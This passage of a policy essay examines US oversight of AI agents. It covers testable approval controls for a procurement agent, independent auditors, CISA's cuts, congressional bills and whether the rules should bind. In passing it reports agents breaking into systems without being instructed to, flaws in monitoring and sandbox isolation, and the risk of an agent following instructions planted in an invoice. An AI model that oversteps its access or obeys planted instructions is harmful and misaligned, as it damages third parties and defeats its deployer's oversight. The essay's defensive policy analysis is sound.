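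The guidance also recommends limiting an agent's privileges to "the minimum required for its task". An assessor can list the procurement agent's privileges in an afternoon, but can't judge whether they are the minimum until the deployer has written down the task, a step the guidance doesn't specify. If the written task is "manage procurement", almost any permission will pass.

A third recommendation is to prevent agents from taking "high impact actions or outputs without prior human approval". The assessor can check whether an approval step exists, but the deployer decides which actions are high-impact. A deployer that puts nothing in that category complies perfectly. For the procurement agent, a testable version might read as follows:

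1. If approvals for one invoice total more than $200, or the supplier's bank details have changed in the past 30 days, the policy service must hold the payment until a named finance employee approves it.
2. The agent must not be able to change the limit, the list of approvers or the approval records.
3. The system must record who approved the payment, when, and exactly what that person saw, and must keep the record for two years.
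4. Every three months, someone from outside the finance department must use the agent's credentials to attempt ten such payments without approval, including one invoice split into parts. The system must hold or refuse all ten.

Two assessors working separately should reach the same verdict on each of these. Even with the rewritten requirement, they can't tell whether the finance employee thought about the invoice before approving it, and a fraudster who learns of the $200 limit will bill for $199. The agencies could not have set that limit for everybody, but they could have asked each deployer to write down its own.

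### The dispute over outside auditors

A deployer that assesses itself has a reason to be lenient. The Careful Adoption guidance recommends regular third-party reviews of systems with high privileges. In October, the Key Practices encouraged AI companies to work with "independent, external auditors", as Johnson reported.

Critics want AI companies to rely less on small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and more on established security firms. An AI company could reasonably hire both, since the security firms probably know more about isolating networks, where several of the summer's tests failed, and the research organisations probably know more about how models behave. METR also found flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring, which suggests that it doesn't simply approve whatever it sees.

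The outsiders' independence is a separate problem. According to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026), the AI companies control the scope, terms and timing of the outsiders' work. Even a famous security firm would lack independence if its client decided what it could examine and publish. Outside involvement doesn't guarantee competence either. For example, Anthropic's test machines had internet access because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner.

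A bill from Senator Mark Warner would direct the Federal Trade Commission to create independent bodies to vet vendors of AI agents (Sabin (2026), in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). In October, Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell and Republican Senator Mike Rounds urged the administration to set federal safety standards and require independent testing (Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

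An ordinary deployer will face this problem mostly when it buys an agent. The vendor may offer a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines the vendor's security controls. The report may confirm that the vendor reviews its employees' access and encrypts its data without addressing whether the agent follows instructions planted in an invoice. Before relying on the report, the deployer should find out who chose its scope and whether the auditor tested the agent itself.

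### CISA's reduced capacity

CISA can't fine a company for ignoring its advice on agents. Its capacity still matters because it issues directives to civilian agencies and supports critical infrastructure operators who can't afford to hire much help.

CISA has lost about a third of its workforce under President Trump, according to *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026). The administration asked Congress to cut the agency's budget by $495 million, and Congress reduced the cut to around $300 million. The proposed 2027 budget is roughly $2.49 billion, $386 million (about 13%) below the 2025 figure. In late August, CISA stopped offering infrastructure operators six kinds of free security assessment, calling them redundant.

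James Lewis, a former architect of US cyber policy, told McKay that many local water utilities have about 12 employees, one of whom does cybersecurity "in his spare time". Such a utility is unlikely to work through a hundred recommendations just on agents. CISA still publishes advice, including three documents on agents in 2026, but explaining it to thousands of small operators takes far more people than writing it.

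GovExec's *White House cyber office hire triggers leadership changes inside infrastructure security agency* (2026) reported in June that CISA was preparing to expand hiring, and the agency's acting director, Nick Andersen, has since promised "hundreds" of new staff. Trump has nominated Michael LoSapio, security chief of the software company Palantir, as director. But the planned hiring conflicts with a budget proposal that would cut the agency further. Sabin (2026), in *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment*, also describes wider turnover in the administration's top cybersecurity posts.

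CISA was also "nowhere to be seen" in the White House's new AI task force in early October (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). A month later, experts warned that without CISA the group could struggle in its work with infrastructure operators (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). Agencies can cooperate without announcing it, so the task force may still consult CISA despite the agency's absence from public discussions.

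Trump's AI task force has discussed how to encourage infrastructure operators to describe attacks without fear of legal consequences, a subject close to CISA's usual work (Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026)). Michael Daniel, a White House cyber coordinator under President Obama, said in the spring that CISA would normally help policymakers understand such threats but lacked "the bench strength" to take part (Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026)).

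### Bills before Congress

Several bills would turn parts of the guidance into law or punish those who ignore it. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would affect deployers most directly. It would give NIST a year to write standards on finding every agent in an organisation's systems, verifying who built and operates each one, monitoring them and revoking their access. Most companies would not have to follow the standards, but according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026), federal contractors and agencies would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. The bill's supporters include Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, which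 sell network security products.

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. A deployer's liability would depend largely on how the final text treated an agent that broke into a supplier's server without anyone instructing it to.

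Senator Ed Markey's bill would create a federal Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The board could subpoena witnesses and examine hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, as well as near-misses. The president would appoint its five members, no more than three from one party, and the Senate would confirm them for five-year terms. It would resemble the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. Like that board, it would not assign legal fault, which should make witnesses more willing to talk.

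Markey complains that the companies involved control what the public learns. OpenAI's breach of the Australian portal supports this. The company learned of the breach in August and, according to Australia's prime minister, sent its findings to a general government inbox on 10 September. But Markey's board might not have investigated that case, because the portal belonged to a foreign government. An earlier body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, could not issue subpoenas, and the administration dismissed its members in January 2025.

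*Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a second proposal for a review board and plans for safeguards on federal AI agents. In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were also negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

Other proposals focus on the companies that develop AI. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran want the Department of Homeland Security to be able to order leading AI firms to slow or shut down dangerous models. O'Grady (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, objects that mandatory shutdown switches would endanger critical infrastructure. The Clipper Chip was a 1990s government plan for encryption that officials could unlock, and critics feared that others would learn to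 unlock it too. Attackers could similarly target a remote off switch for an agent that runs part of a power grid.

### Whether the rules should bind

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Starks (2026), in *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*, expects them to oversee CISA's cuts and AI aggressively. A House hearing on 2 December previewed the debate (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). Morgan Plummer of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation called for mandatory testing before release, reports of serious incidents and access for independent evaluators.

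The economic case for binding rules is that a careless deployer may not pay for the damage it causes. If its procurement agent damages a supplier's website, the supplier bears the loss, so the deployer has less reason to spend money on prevention. A company that does pay for good controls also has higher costs than a competitor that doesn't.

Republicans at the hearing wanted to use existing law first. Representative Eric Burlison mentioned the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the laws against fraud and theft. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute argued that the summer's incidents trace back to people, who "designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials, set the objectives", and that the law can hold them to reasonable care. This is a good answer to anyone who blames the agent, but Johnson notes that criminal liability under that Act requires intent to gain unauthorised access, and in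 many of the reported cases nobody had asked the agent to break in.

Liability after the event also depends on the victim finding out who caused the harm and proving carelessness. The deployer holds the logs, but it may not have kept any. Requiring deployers to keep protected logs and an inventory would therefore make existing law work better. Chilson's side could support that requirement without accepting the rest of what Plummer wants.

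Burlison also objects that a regulation may take two or three years to write, and that by then the technology will probably look "entirely different". This is persuasive for rules about how to test a model, since last year's attacks are already a poor guide to this year's agents. The objection is much weaker for inventories, separate accounts and access limits, which security engineers have recommended for decades. Voluntary guidance can be slow too, and the control overlay for agents is still missing.

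The staff time needed is a more serious objection for small companies. Suppose the procurement agent saves its organisation ten hours a month, and preparing evidence for an assessor uses up six of them: one to check the inventory, two to match payments to approvals and three for a share of the quarterly tests. Applying the strict rules only to agents that can move money, change important records or act on other organisations' systems would avoid this work for other agents, though someone would have to check that agents were classified correctly.

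The administration's position makes broad rules unlikely for now. Sabin reported that US officials urged other G20 governments in September to take a hands-off approach to AI. In November, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*. If Trump vetoed a bill, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to make it law. Conditions on federal contracts are more plausible, because the government can present them as decisions about what it buys.
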